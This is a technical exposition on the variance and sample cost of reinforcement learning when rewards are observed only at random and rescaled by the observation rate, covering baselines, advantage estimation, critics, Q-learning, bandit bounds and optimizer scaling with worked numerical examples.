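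### Why late rewards carry more noise

A score averages to zero whatever happened earlier in the episode, so scores from different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. If each score has variance F, the gradient estimate multiplies the tenth reward by the sum of the first ten scores, which has variance 10F, and the hundredth reward by a sum with variance 100F.

The policy gradient credits a late reward to every action that led up to it. Suppose the learner sees each reward with probability p = 0.1, and the hundredth reward is 1. If the learner sees that reward, it records 10, and the excess of 9 makes all 100 actions of the episode look better than they were. The same error in the first reward affects only the first action.

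Discounting limits this growth. With γ = 0.99 and equal rewards, the noise contributed by each reward peaks around the 50th step and then declines. Most practical code drops the factor γ^t in front of each score. Reward k then multiplies the sum z_k + γz_{k−1} + γ²z_{k−2} + …, which gives older scores smaller weights and whose variance levels off at about 50F.

*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) studies an algorithm that keeps a running discounted sum of scores, called an eligibility trace. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the trace by γ, adds the newest score, and multiplies the updated trace by the newest reward. The quantity that determines the mask noise is therefore already in memory at every step.

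### A worked example

In the same 100-step episode, the reward is 1 at every step, there is no discounting, and the observation rate is 0.1. Each score has variance F. The agent's actions don't affect the rewards, so the true gradient is zero and the whole estimate is noise.

With full observation and no baseline, the first score multiplies a return of 100, the second a return of 99, and so on down to 1. The variance is

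$$(100^2 + 99^2 + \dots + 1^2)\,F = 338{,}350F$$

The mask noise is

$$9 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100)\,F = 9 \times 5{,}050F = 45{,}450F$$

Hiding nine rewards in ten thus raises the variance by only 13%. The last 50 rewards account for three quarters of the mask noise. At p = 0.01, the factor of 9 becomes 99 and the mask noise is 499,950F, about one and a half times the full-observation variance.

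If the whole return of 100 arrives at the last step, the mask noise at p = 0.1 raises the variance by 900% instead of 13%. Every score is then multiplied by 100, so the full-observation variance is 1,000,000F, and the mask noise adds 9 × 100² × 100F = 9,000,000F.

The simplest form of REINFORCE multiplies every score by the total reward of the episode, including rewards that came before the action. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction (2019)* notes that leaving out the earlier rewards keeps the estimate unbiased, because later actions cannot affect them. In the 100-step example, leaving them out reduces the full-observation variance from 1,000,000F to 338,350F and the mask noise from 90,000F to 45,450F, because each reward no longer multiplies the scores of later actions.

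### What a baseline leaves behind

The 13% is small only because the gradient without a baseline is already so noisy. A perfect baseline predicts each return exactly, as 100, 99 and so on. Subtracting it removes all of the 338,350F but leaves the 45,450F, because the baseline does not appear in the formula for mask noise.

The mask noise comes from the coin tosses that decide which rewards are hidden, and a baseline can't predict those tosses. The table compares four baselines in the example at p = 0.1. Its last column gives the noise ratio κ, which is the mask noise divided by both (1/p − 1) and the full-observation variance.

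| Baseline | Full-observation variance | Mask noise | Mask noise as share of total | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 338,350F | 45,450F | 12% | 0.015 |
| Always 50.5, the average return | 83,325F | 45,450F | 35% | 0.06 |
| 10% too low at every step | 3,384F | 45,450F | 93% | 1.5 |
| Perfect | 0 | 45,450F | 100% | infinite |

As the baseline improves, the mask accounts for a larger share of the variance, so masking increases the variance proportionally more in a training run with a good critic than in one without a critic. A good baseline is still worth having, since the perfect one cuts the total variance from 383,800F to 45,450F.

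Real tasks have other noise that a baseline can't remove. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of the gradient at a single step into three parts, which come from the choice of state, the choice of action in that state, and everything that happens after the action. The baseline affects only the part due to the action. Mask noise belongs to the third part, because the coin tosses for the current and later rewards happen after the agent acts.

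Tucker and colleagues measured these parts on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, using agents that received every reward. With plain discounted returns and an ideal baseline that depended only on the state, the variance from later events was much larger than the remaining variance from the action. On such a task, κ stays finite however good the baseline is, and mask noise matters only if it is large compared with the noise from later events.

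Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, measured gradient variance in language models learning to solve mathematics problems. The model's actions are the words and word fragments it writes, and the reward depends on whether its answer is correct. Subtracting a learned baseline reduced this variance by about 30% compared with REINFORCE.

That experiment did not mask rewards, but the formula predicts the effect of masking them. If V is the variance with full observation and no baseline, and the only reward comes at the end, then at p = 0.1 the mask noise adds at least 9V, for a total of at least 10V. A baseline that reduced the variance by 30% with full observation would leave the mask noise unchanged, so the total would still be at least 9.7V, a reduction of at most 3%.

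More elaborate corrections have the same limit. Pan and colleagues also subtract the estimated advantage of each later action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. In a deterministic environment, exact values and advantages predict the return perfectly, so subtracting them removes all the variance from later actions. With rescaled rewards, the same sequence of actions can produce many different recorded returns, so the prediction is off by exactly the mask noise.

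### Subtracting before or after masking

Episode-level masking offers a way around this limit. With a single toss m for the episode, the learner can combine the return with the baseline in two ways:

$$\frac{m\,G}{p} - b \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{m\,(G - b)}{p}$$

The gradient is unbiased whether the learner subtracts the baseline b from the return G before or after masking, because the result equals G − b on average over the random mask. Suppose the return is 105, the baseline is 100 and the probability p of seeing an episode is 0.1. Subtracting after masking gives 950 for a seen episode and −100 for an unseen one, while subtracting before masking gives 50 and 0. Both pairs average 5, but the first varies much more.

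The value of −100 makes an unseen episode look very bad and lowers the probability of every action in it. Subtracting first means that an unseen episode has no effect on the policy.

In the 100-step example, subtracting the baseline after masking leaves mask noise of 9 × 338,350F, or about 3,045,000F, whichever baseline is used. Subtracting it before masking reduces the noise to about 750,000F with the constant baseline, 30,000F with the baseline that is 10% too low, and zero with the perfect one. The 30,000F is less than the 45,450F from step-level masking. Although episode-level masking makes the returns in this example ten times noisier, it can give a less noisy gradient than step-level masking if a good baseline is subtracted before masking.

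A general formula, again derived directly, covers the second order. If g is the fully observed gradient estimate with the baseline already subtracted, the mask noise is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2 = \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\Bigl(\mathrm{Var}(g) + \lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert^2\Bigr)$$

The true gradient ∇J does not depend on the baseline, so the baseline that minimizes variance with full observation also minimizes the mask noise.

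That baseline can differ from the expected return. Pan and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions, paying 1 and 0, where a single parameter sets the probability q of the better action. When q is above 2/3, subtracting the expected return, which is q, increases the variance. Weaver and Tao cite an older result by Dayan for problems with two actions. His baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action, which gives 1 − q here.

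The next table gives the total variance of one gradient estimate for this problem under a mask with p = 0.1. Each episode has only one step, so step-level and episode-level masking are the same.

| Estimate | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1.188 | 0.082 |
| Expected return, subtracted after masking | 1.125 | 0.139 |
| Expected return, subtracted before masking | 0.563 | 0.649 |
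| Dayan's baseline, subtracted before masking | 0.563 | 0.073 |

At q = 0.5, subtracting the baseline before masking halves the variance. At q = 0.9, subtracting the expected return makes the variance nearly eight times as large as with no baseline. The agent rarely picks the worse action, but that action has a large score. Its reward of 0 would add nothing to the gradient, but subtracting 0.9 turns it into −0.9, which is then multiplied by ten whenever the learner sees the reward. Dayan's baseline of 0.1 avoids this problem.

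*DUET (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026)* applies a similar mask to language models, but does so to reduce the compute used on long answers. If an answer has not reached a recognizable result by a certain length, the method lets the model finish it with probability ε and multiplies its contribution to the gradient by 1/ε. It stops the other unresolved answers at that length and leaves them out of the gradient.

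The contribution already has a baseline subtracted, so this is the order that benefits from a good baseline. Hu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the baseline does not depend on the model's actions, and that the second moment rises by at most (1 − ε)/ε times the part of it that comes from unfinished answers. That factor is 1/p − 1 with ε in place of p. The proof does not fully cover their training runs, which compare each answer with others to the same question and divide by the spread of those answers' rewards.

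With step-level masking, the same trick works only if the learner has something to subtract from each reward, so a baseline for the return does not help. Weaver and Tao instead subtract a constant from every reward and prove that the best constant approaches the long-run average reward as γ approaches 1. In simulations of a three-state system, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 and very close to the average at γ = 0.99.

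They assumed full observation, but their constant can also reduce mask noise if the learner subtracts it before masking. In the 100-step example, subtracting 1 from the rewards makes them all zero, which removes the mask noise. If the agent's actions affect the episode's length, the learner has to add the constant back at every step, as in the example of the grader's scores.

Subtracting first has one practical cost: unlike plain rescaling, it requires the learner to know which rewards it missed.

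### Generalized advantage estimation

Another way to reduce the noise is to rely less on distant rewards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, replace the return minus the baseline with a sum of one-step surprises:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

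Here V is the critic, and δ_t is the reward at step t plus the change in the critic's prediction from step t to the next step. λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the full return minus the baseline V(s_t). At λ = 0 the estimate uses only one reward and uses the critic's prediction for the rest of the return.

Putting rescaled rewards into this formula, with the critic held fixed, gives the mask noise of the advantage estimate:

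$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_t \mid \text{trajectory}) = \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{2l}\, r_{t+l}^2$$

For an endless stream of rewards of 1 with γ = 0.99, the sum and the resulting standard deviation are as follows.

| λ | Sum | Standard deviation of mask noise at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 | 21.3 |
| 0.99 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| 0.95 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
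| 0 | 1 | 3 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 cuts the variance to about a sixth. It also reduces the noise in the gradient, because each reward now mainly weights the scores of recent actions. In the 100-step example without discounting, λ = 0.95 reduces the mask noise from 45,450F to about 8,400F, a reduction that no ordinary baseline could achieve.

Lowering λ reduces the variance but adds bias. Suppose an action leads to a reward 50 steps later. At λ = 0.95, that reward enters the action's advantage estimate with only 8% of the weight it has at λ = 1. The rest has to come from the critic's value estimates for the states in between. If those estimates don't yet reflect the later reward, the action gets too little credit.

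Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 adds no bias however bad the critic is, and that lower values add bias only when the critic is wrong. They consider bias more harmful than variance, because more data do not remove it and the agent may settle on a poor policy. For example, when Pan and colleagues trained a language model using the critic's advantage estimates alone instead of sampled returns, the model learned faster at first, but its progress then slowed while the unbiased method kept improving.

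Masking adds variance at every λ, and it adds the most at λ = 1. If the critic's quality were fixed, the best λ should therefore be lower when the learner misses many rewards. But the critic has to learn from the same masked rewards, so masking can affect its quality too.

### A noisier critic

A critic usually learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and a target. Rescaling leaves the average target unchanged but makes each target noisier. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) gives the variance of the one-step target r_t + γV(s_{t+1}), which includes the full variance of the reward. If every reward is 1, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the mask adds 9 to the variance of this target. It adds about 452 if the target is instead the discounted return of an endless stream of such rewards.

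In a simple case, the agent always receives a reward of 1 from a given state, and the episode then ends. At each visit, the critic moves its prediction for that state a fraction α of the way towards the latest target. With full observation, the prediction settles at 1. With rescaled rewards at p = 0.1, it keeps fluctuating around 1 with variance 9α/(2 − α). The standard deviation is 0.69 for α = 0.1 and 0.21 for α = 0.01, but the smaller step makes the critic about ten times slower to follow changes in the policy.

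Romoff and colleagues tested the same kind of randomness, without rescaling the rewards, on a chain of five states. The agent received each reward with probability 0.5 and otherwise got 0. A critic that learned from average past rewards predicted returns more accurately over 100 episodes than one that learned from each reward as it came, even when it took large steps.

How much a noisy critic harms the policy depends on how it is used. As a baseline, it adds variance but no bias. An error of e in the prediction for a state adds about e²F to the variance of that step's contribution to the gradient. In one of the three model sizes that Pan and colleagues tested, adding advantage estimates did not reduce the variance further, probably because a few states had extreme prediction errors.

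With λ below 1, the critic's errors also bias the gradient. All episodes in a batch use the same critic, so adding episodes to the batch does not average these errors out. Some of the mask noise that a lower λ removes from the advantage estimates can therefore return through the critic as an error shared across the batch.

### Q-learning and the maximum

Q-learning faces a further problem because its target contains a maximum:

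$$\tilde{r}_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

The maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value the learner has overestimated. Suppose two actions always pay 1, and the agent has tried each ten times at p = 0.1. Each average of ten rescaled rewards equals the number of rewards seen, which is 0 about 35% of the time and 2 or more about 26% of the time. Each average has an expected value of 1, but the expected value of the larger one is 1.5. With ten such actions, the expected value of the largest is about 2.6.

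With full observation, all these estimates would be exactly 1, so taking their maximum would cause no overestimation. Under the mask, Q-learning copies the overestimate into the values of earlier states, where another maximum can add to it. An agent may then prefer a state only because the state offers many actions the agent has rarely tried.

The error shrinks as the estimates improve, and it eventually disappears under the conditions of Wang and colleagues' convergence proof. With a constant step size, the estimates never stop fluctuating, and some overestimation can remain. Skipping the steps with unseen rewards avoids the problem in this example because each action's reward is fixed.

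## How many more steps and labels are needed

A learner can offset mask noise by averaging its gradient over more episodes. The number of extra episodes depends on κ, the ratio of the mask noise to the noise the gradient has when every reward is seen. Each seen reward requires a label. The total number of labels can rise or fall, because the learner runs more episodes but needs labels for only a fraction of the steps in each.

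### The step and label multipliers

The average of N independent gradient estimates has 1/N of the variance of one. Let V be the full-observation variance of a single episode's estimate. By the decomposition in the previous section, the variance at observation rate p is V·[1 + (1/p − 1)κ]. If N(p) is the number of episodes that gives a chosen variance, then

$$\frac{N(p)}{N(1)} = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\kappa$$

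The number of steps grows by the same factor if the average episode length stays the same. Only a fraction p of the steps produces a label, so the number of labels changes by

$$p\left[1 + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\kappa\right] = p + (1-p)\,\kappa$$

| κ | p | Episodes, compared with full observation | Labels, compared with full observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
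| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10.9 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 298 | 2.98 |

As p approaches zero, the label multiplier approaches κ. Partial observation therefore requires fewer labels but more steps when κ is below 1, and more of both when κ is above 1.

The same effect occurs in household surveys. If people who live together mostly agree, one interview in each of 1,000 homes gives a better estimate for the town than four interviews in each of 250 homes. In the 100-step example without a baseline, most of the variance comes from the agent's random actions, and more labels from the same episode do little to reduce it. In that example κ is 0.015, so at p = 0.1 the learner needs 1.13 times as many episodes as with every step labeled, but only 0.11 times as many labels.

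When each episode has only one reward, rescaling cannot reduce the number of labels needed, because κ for the average reward is E[r²]/Var(r), which is never below 1. The grader's scores, with mean 10 and variance 1, have κ = 101, so at p = 0.1 the learner needs 910 times as many attempts and 91 times as many labels as it would with every reward seen. Subtracting 10 from the scores before masking lowers κ to 1, so the learner needs ten times as many attempts but the same number of labels.

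### Why a better baseline raises κ

A baseline reduces V but usually does not change the mask noise, so κ rises as the baseline improves. The next table gives the number of episodes and labels needed to reduce the variance of the averaged gradient to 1,000F in the earlier 100-step example with a reward of 1 at every step, where F is the variance of one score.

| Baseline | κ | Episodes at p = 1 | Episodes at p = 0.1 | Labels at p = 1 | Labels at p = 0.1 |
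|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 338 | 384 | 33,800 | 3,840 |
| Always 50.5 | 0.06 | 83 | 129 | 8,330 | 1,290 |
| 10% too low at every step | 1.5 | 3.4 | 49 | 338 | 488 |

Masking adds about 45 episodes in every row, which is small relative to 338 but very large relative to 3.4. The good baseline therefore has the largest multipliers, but it still needs the fewest episodes and labels at either rate.

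The noise ratio can also rise during training as the critic learns to predict returns, so a labeling rate that saves labels early on may later use more than necessary.

When the only reward comes at the end, κ is at least 1 without a baseline. Subtracting a baseline as good as Pan and colleagues' after masking would raise κ to at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43. At p = 0.1, a κ of 1.43 means about 14 times as many episodes and 1.4 times as many labels. Subtracting the baseline before masking would bring κ back to roughly 1.

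### Choosing a rate when labels cost money

If the trainer can choose p, the best choice depends on prices. Suppose a label costs c times as much as a step. The total cost is then proportional to

$$\left[1 + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\kappa\right](1 + c\,p)$$

For κ below 1, this cost is smallest at p = √(κ / ((1 − κ)c)), or at p = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With κ = 0.1 and labels that cost 100 times as much as steps, the best p is about 0.033. Compared with full observation, the learner then runs 3.9 times as many episodes and uses 0.13 times as many labels, for about a sixth of the total cost. For κ of 1 or more, full observation is cheapest, because hiding rewards adds steps and saves no labels.

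A trainer can measure κ on a small batch of episodes with every reward visible. Applying two independent artificial masks to each episode gives two gradient estimates. Half the average squared difference between them is the mask noise. Dividing the mask noise by (1/p − 1) and by the variance of the unmasked estimates gives κ.

### From variance to the length of training

Equal gradient variance is a strict target, and a learner may do well enough with noisier gradients. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, analyse how noise affects the number of updates. Their method takes steps against a noisy gradient of a function f, which for a policy would be the negative of the expected return. The noisy gradient must be right on average and have variance of at most σ². The true gradient may change by no more than L times the distance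 moved. With the best constant step size, N updates guarantee

$$\frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 \le \frac{L D^2}{N} + \frac{2 D \sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where the gradient is taken at a randomly chosen point along the way, and D² is 2/L times the gap between the starting value of f and its minimum. The term LD²/N would be there without any noise. The other term shrinks more slowly, so it dominates in long runs. Once it does, the number of updates needed for a given accuracy is proportional to σ².

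The table below gives the N that brings the bound down to 0.01 when L = D = 1, first with the original variance and then with ten times that variance. A mask with p = 0.1 multiplies the variance by ten when κ is 1.

| σ² with full observation | Updates | Updates with ten times the variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 122 | 186 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 583 | 4,200 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 40,200 | 400,200 | 10 |

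The full multiplier of 10 applies only when noise already limits the speed of training. When gradients are nearly exact, the same mask adds about 50% to the training time.

The step size must also shrink. Ghadimi and Lan set it to D/(σ√N), or 1/L if that is smaller. In the noisy case, ten times the variance and ten times as many updates make the step size ten times smaller. Ten small updates, each from one episode, then move the policy about as far as one large update averaged over ten episodes.

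*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that with a fixed step size, the learner quickly gets close to the minimum of a bowl-shaped function, but noise then prevents further progress. People often cut the step size whenever progress stalls, and each halving doubles the number of iterations required. As with the critic's fluctuating predictions, the remaining variance is roughly proportional to the step size, so with ten times the noise, the step must be about ten times smaller to leave the same variance.

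*Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) applies this theory to REINFORCE. The usual estimate is that REINFORCE needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to reduce the length of the gradient to ε. The paper traces this figure to Ghadimi and Lan's analysis, not to the original work on REINFORCE. Ghadimi and Lan bound the squared length, so their 1/ε² becomes 1/ε⁴ here.

A small gradient does not guarantee a good policy, since the learner may be stuck on a plateau. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proves the stronger result that the average performance of REINFORCE approaches that of the best policy, even with one episode per update. Earlier proofs needed ever larger batches. The result covers finite problems in which the policy has a separate parameter for each action in each state and a penalty keeps it from ruling out any action.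 The gradient estimates must also stay below a fixed limit. Rescaling meets this condition at any fixed p above zero, because a reward between 0 and 1 is at most 1/p after division by p, but the limit rises as p falls.

### When a large batch absorbs the noise

A learner that already averages over many episodes may hardly notice the mask. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, compare the variance of the gradient with its squared length. In the notation used here, their simplified noise scale is

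$$B = \frac{V}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}$$

An update from a batch of b episodes makes at most 1/(1 + B/b) of the progress possible with an exact gradient, where B is the noise scale. Doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per update when b is far below B, and adds almost nothing when b is far above it.

Seeing rewards on only a random fraction p of steps multiplies the number of episodes needed, B, by 1 + (1/p − 1)κ. If B is 1,000 with full observation, it becomes 10,000 when κ = 1 and p = 0.1.

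| Episodes per batch | Progress per update, p = 1 | Progress per update, p = 0.1 | Updates needed, compared with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 91% | 1.09 |

In the last row, the learner needs 9% more updates but uses only a tenth of the labels in each, so it saves 89% of its labels even though κ is 1. Most of those labels were redundant, so a smaller batch with every reward visible would also have saved them, along with many episodes.

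The noise scale B also gives κ for episode-level masking when the learner subtracts the baseline before masking, because the formula from the previous section then reduces to κ = 1 + 1/B. At B = 1,000, κ is 1.001, so the number of labels needed barely changes with p. The learner only has to run episodes until it has about as many labelled ones as before.

McCandlish and colleagues checked their theory on eight tasks, including Atari games and the computer game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude, and it grew during training. They acknowledge that their derivation makes many unfounded assumptions. They also did not test the formula with hidden rewards, so the figures for masked rewards are an extension of their work.

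### Why some bounds grow as 1/p²

The variance of a rescaled reward grows roughly as 1/p, but some published guarantees grow as 1/p², often because of the inequality used in the proof.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent values is far from its mean. It uses only the width R of the range the values can take:

$$\Pr(\text{error} \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{R^2}\right)$$

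Dividing by p gives a reward between 0 and 1 a range of 1/p, so the n required by Hoeffding's inequality grows as 1/p². The inequality has to allow for values that are 0 half the time and 1/p half the time, even though a mask at p = 0.01 produces the large value, on average, at most once in a hundred steps.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance v, along with the largest possible distance b from the mean:

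$$\Pr(\text{error} \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2v + 2b\varepsilon/3}\right)$$

For a rescaled reward, v and b are both at most 1/p, so n grows only as 1/p. The table shows how many visits each inequality requires for a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, if the estimate must be within 0.1 of the true mean with 95% probability.

| p | Rescaled rewards, Hoeffding | Rescaled rewards, Bernstein | Seen rewards only, Hoeffding (average visits) |
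|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 197 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 18,400 | 3,740 | 1,840 |
| 0.01 | 1,840,000 | 39,200 | 18,400 |

The last column is for a learner that skips unseen rewards. The values it uses stay between 0 and 1, so it needs 184 seen rewards whatever the value of p, and collecting them takes 184/p visits on average. For this learner, even Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of visits that grows as 1/p.

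Wang and colleagues analyse phased Q-learning, which draws a fixed number of samples for every state and action in each phase. They bound the total number of samples by a quantity proportional to 1/det(C)², where C is the matrix of reading errors. For masked 0-or-1 rewards, det(C) is p, so the bound grows as 1/p². Their proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the range of the surrogate reward. Using Bernstein's inequality instead would reduce the growth in that step of the proof to 1/p.

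Their bound is even looser with more reward values. For M possible values including 0, a mask gives det(C) = p^(M−1). With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at p = 0.1, the determinant is 0.01 and the bound grows by a factor of 10,000. But the rescaled rewards are 0, 10 and 20, so even a range-based bound grows by at most a factor of 100.

The learner must estimate both the rewards and how actions change the state, and the same proof uses only the harder of these two tasks. The mask therefore matters only when estimating the rewards is harder. For 0-or-1 rewards, this happens only when p/2 is below 1 − γ, which at γ = 0.99 means p below 0.02. The final theorem, however, keeps only the reward term.

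### Bandits with a limited number of labels

Bandit theory gives a sharper answer because the upper and lower bounds match. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys the label-efficient setting. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one of K arms and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, which an adversary may have chosen. The learner can observe its loss in at most m rounds. Its regret is the expected difference between its total loss and that of the best single arm.

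The best guarantee that any algorithm can give against every adversary is a regret of order

$$n\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

Roughly speaking, the learner can achieve this by deciding at random in each round, independently and with probability m/n, whether to look. It needs no more elaborate rule for choosing when to look.

With a learning rate η, EXP3 has regret of at most (ln K)/η + ηnK/2, where K bounds the second moment of the estimated losses. If the learner sees each loss with probability p and divides the losses it sees by p, this bound on the second moment rises to K/p. The best η then gives regret of at most √(2nK ln K / p). This result does not depend on the range of the estimates, so it has no 1/p² factor. Other algorithms remove the ln K, and setting p = m/n then gives the formula above.

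Dividing that formula by n gives a regret per round of order √(K/m), which depends on the number of labels, not the number of rounds. To keep the regret per round at ε, the learner needs on the order of K/ε² labels at any observation rate, and K/(pε²) rounds to collect them. Labels and rounds scale with p in the same way for a policy gradient with κ = 1. A learner with 10 arms that needs 100,000 rounds when it sees every loss needs a million at p = 0.1, with 100,000 labels in both cases. For a fixed number of rounds, hiding 90% of the losses raises the total regret by a factor of about 3.2.

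If each look reveals the losses of all arms, the best regret is of order n√((ln K)/m), which depends on m in the same way. In that setting, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) replaces the fixed probability of looking with the smallest one that still satisfies a known worst-case guarantee. According to the paper, a bandit version would probably need quite a different analysis.

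These are worst cases, and easier problems allow less regret. In *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, Mitra and Gopalan (2019) subtract a prediction from each loss before dividing by the rate, which gives a smaller bound when the best arm's losses vary little.

### Monitored processes with many states

Kazemipour and colleagues extend the analysis to problems with many states, in which the chance of seeing a reward can vary. Let ρ be the smallest observation probability above zero anywhere in the problem. Their algorithm counts its visits and keeps an average of the rewards it has seen. With high probability, the number of steps on which its policy falls more than ε short of the best guaranteed performance is at most of order

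$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

up to logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the maximum length of an episode. "Guaranteed" matters only if some rewards are never visible, in which case the algorithm assumes the worst about them.

The bound grows as 1/ρ because the algorithm skips unseen rewards. The algorithm sees the reward on about ρ·v of v visits, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to those unscaled values. The bound does not cover a learner that divides observed rewards by p.

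Since ρ is a minimum, a single reward that is hard to see can determine the bound. If the agent sees one of the rewards on only one visit in a thousand and the others on every visit, ρ is 0.001, and the bound is as large as if the agent saw every reward that rarely.

1/ρ affects the leading term of the bound only when it exceeds the order of the number of states. Below that point, learning the transitions between states is harder than learning the rewards. In a problem with 1,000 states, hiding nine rewards in ten leaves the leading term unchanged, because the agent needs so many visits to learn the transitions that it sees enough rewards along the way. Wang and colleagues' proof has a similar threshold, but it depends on γ rather than the number of states.

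Could a better algorithm avoid the factor of 1/ρ? Kazemipour and colleagues show that none can in general. They start from a known lower bound for bandits with k arms that pay 0 or 1 at random. To find an arm within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, any algorithm needs at least c₁(k/ε²)ln(c₂/δ) pulls on some problem, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. If each pull reveals its reward only with probability ρ, the limit becomes

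$$c_1\,\frac{k}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{c_2}{\delta}$$

A pull with a hidden reward gives no information about the arms, and it takes 1/ρ pulls on average to get one with a visible reward. For this reason, the paper calls the dependence on 1/ρ essentially unimprovable. The upper and lower bounds match only in their dependence on ρ. The upper bound has ε³ where the lower bound has ε², and the lower bound comes from a bandit, which has no transitions to learn.

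The lower bound also relies on rewards that vary. If each arm always pays the same amount, seeing its reward once is enough, and at p = 0.1, 29 pulls of an arm give a 95% chance of that. A learner that averages rescaled rewards still needs about 3,500 pulls, for a fixed reward of 1, before its average is within 0.1 of the true value with the same probability. The number of pulls grows roughly as 1/p for both learners, but the constant factor is much larger with rescaling.

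### From tables to deep networks

The formula for the step multiplier holds however the policy is stored. For a deep network, it holds at any fixed setting of the weights, provided the baseline does not depend on the masked rewards in the batch. The bounds for Q-learning and monitored processes, by contrast, assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

An agent that uses such a table has to learn every entry from scratch. The plant-watering task that Mohammedalamen and Bowling gave to neural networks has more than 10^18 states, so a bound proportional to the number of states would allow more than 10^18 poor steps. Their agents learned the task anyway, because a network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. Kazemipour and colleagues note that their method, which relies on counting visits, works only when the states can be listed.

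The lower bound for bandits doesn't directly apply to training a network. It allows the arms to be unrelated, so that a reward from one arm gives no information about the others. If similar actions earn similar rewards, a network can estimate a hidden reward from visible ones and may need fewer than 1/p times as many steps.

Sharing can also do harm. One rescaled reward of 100 changes a single entry in a table, but in a network it changes weights that affect predictions for many other states. Wang and colleagues' convergence proof does not cover networks. Ghadimi and Lan's theory allows for them in principle, but it requires a smooth objective and gradients that are correct on average, and an imperfect critic biases the gradients when λ is below 1.

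Even with unbiased gradients, multiplying the length of a whole training run by one value of κ is only an approximation. An agent collects its own data, so two runs that start from the same network but have different masks soon follow different policies and generate different episodes. The noise ratio measured at the start may then be wrong for both.

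## What dividing by p changes inside a training loop

The random mask adds the noise, and dividing by p only changes the scale. At p = 0.1, a reward of 1 is recorded as 1 or 0 without the division, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With the division, it is recorded as 10 or 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation is three times the mean in both cases.

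In the simplest training loop the units don't matter. Plain gradient ascent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so undivided rewards with a learning rate of 0.01 give the same updates as divided rewards with a rate of 0.001, provided the baseline is in the same units as the rewards. Romoff and colleagues set masked rewards to zero without dividing, and they point out that this multiplies the average reward by a positive constant, so the ranking of actions stays the same. (When the observation rate varies with the state or action, the factor is no longer constant and the division is essential.)

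Some parts of a modern training loop cancel any constant scale, so dividing by p has no effect there, but the division can matter a lot for parts that have a fixed size.

### Parts that cancel the scale

Romoff and colleagues trained their simulated robots with Adam, a widely used optimizer. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square, and takes the step

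$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\overline{g}}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}} + \epsilon}$$

where α is the learning rate. Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the square root by 10, so the step stays the same. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. It is usually about 10⁻⁸ and matters only when the gradients are almost that small.

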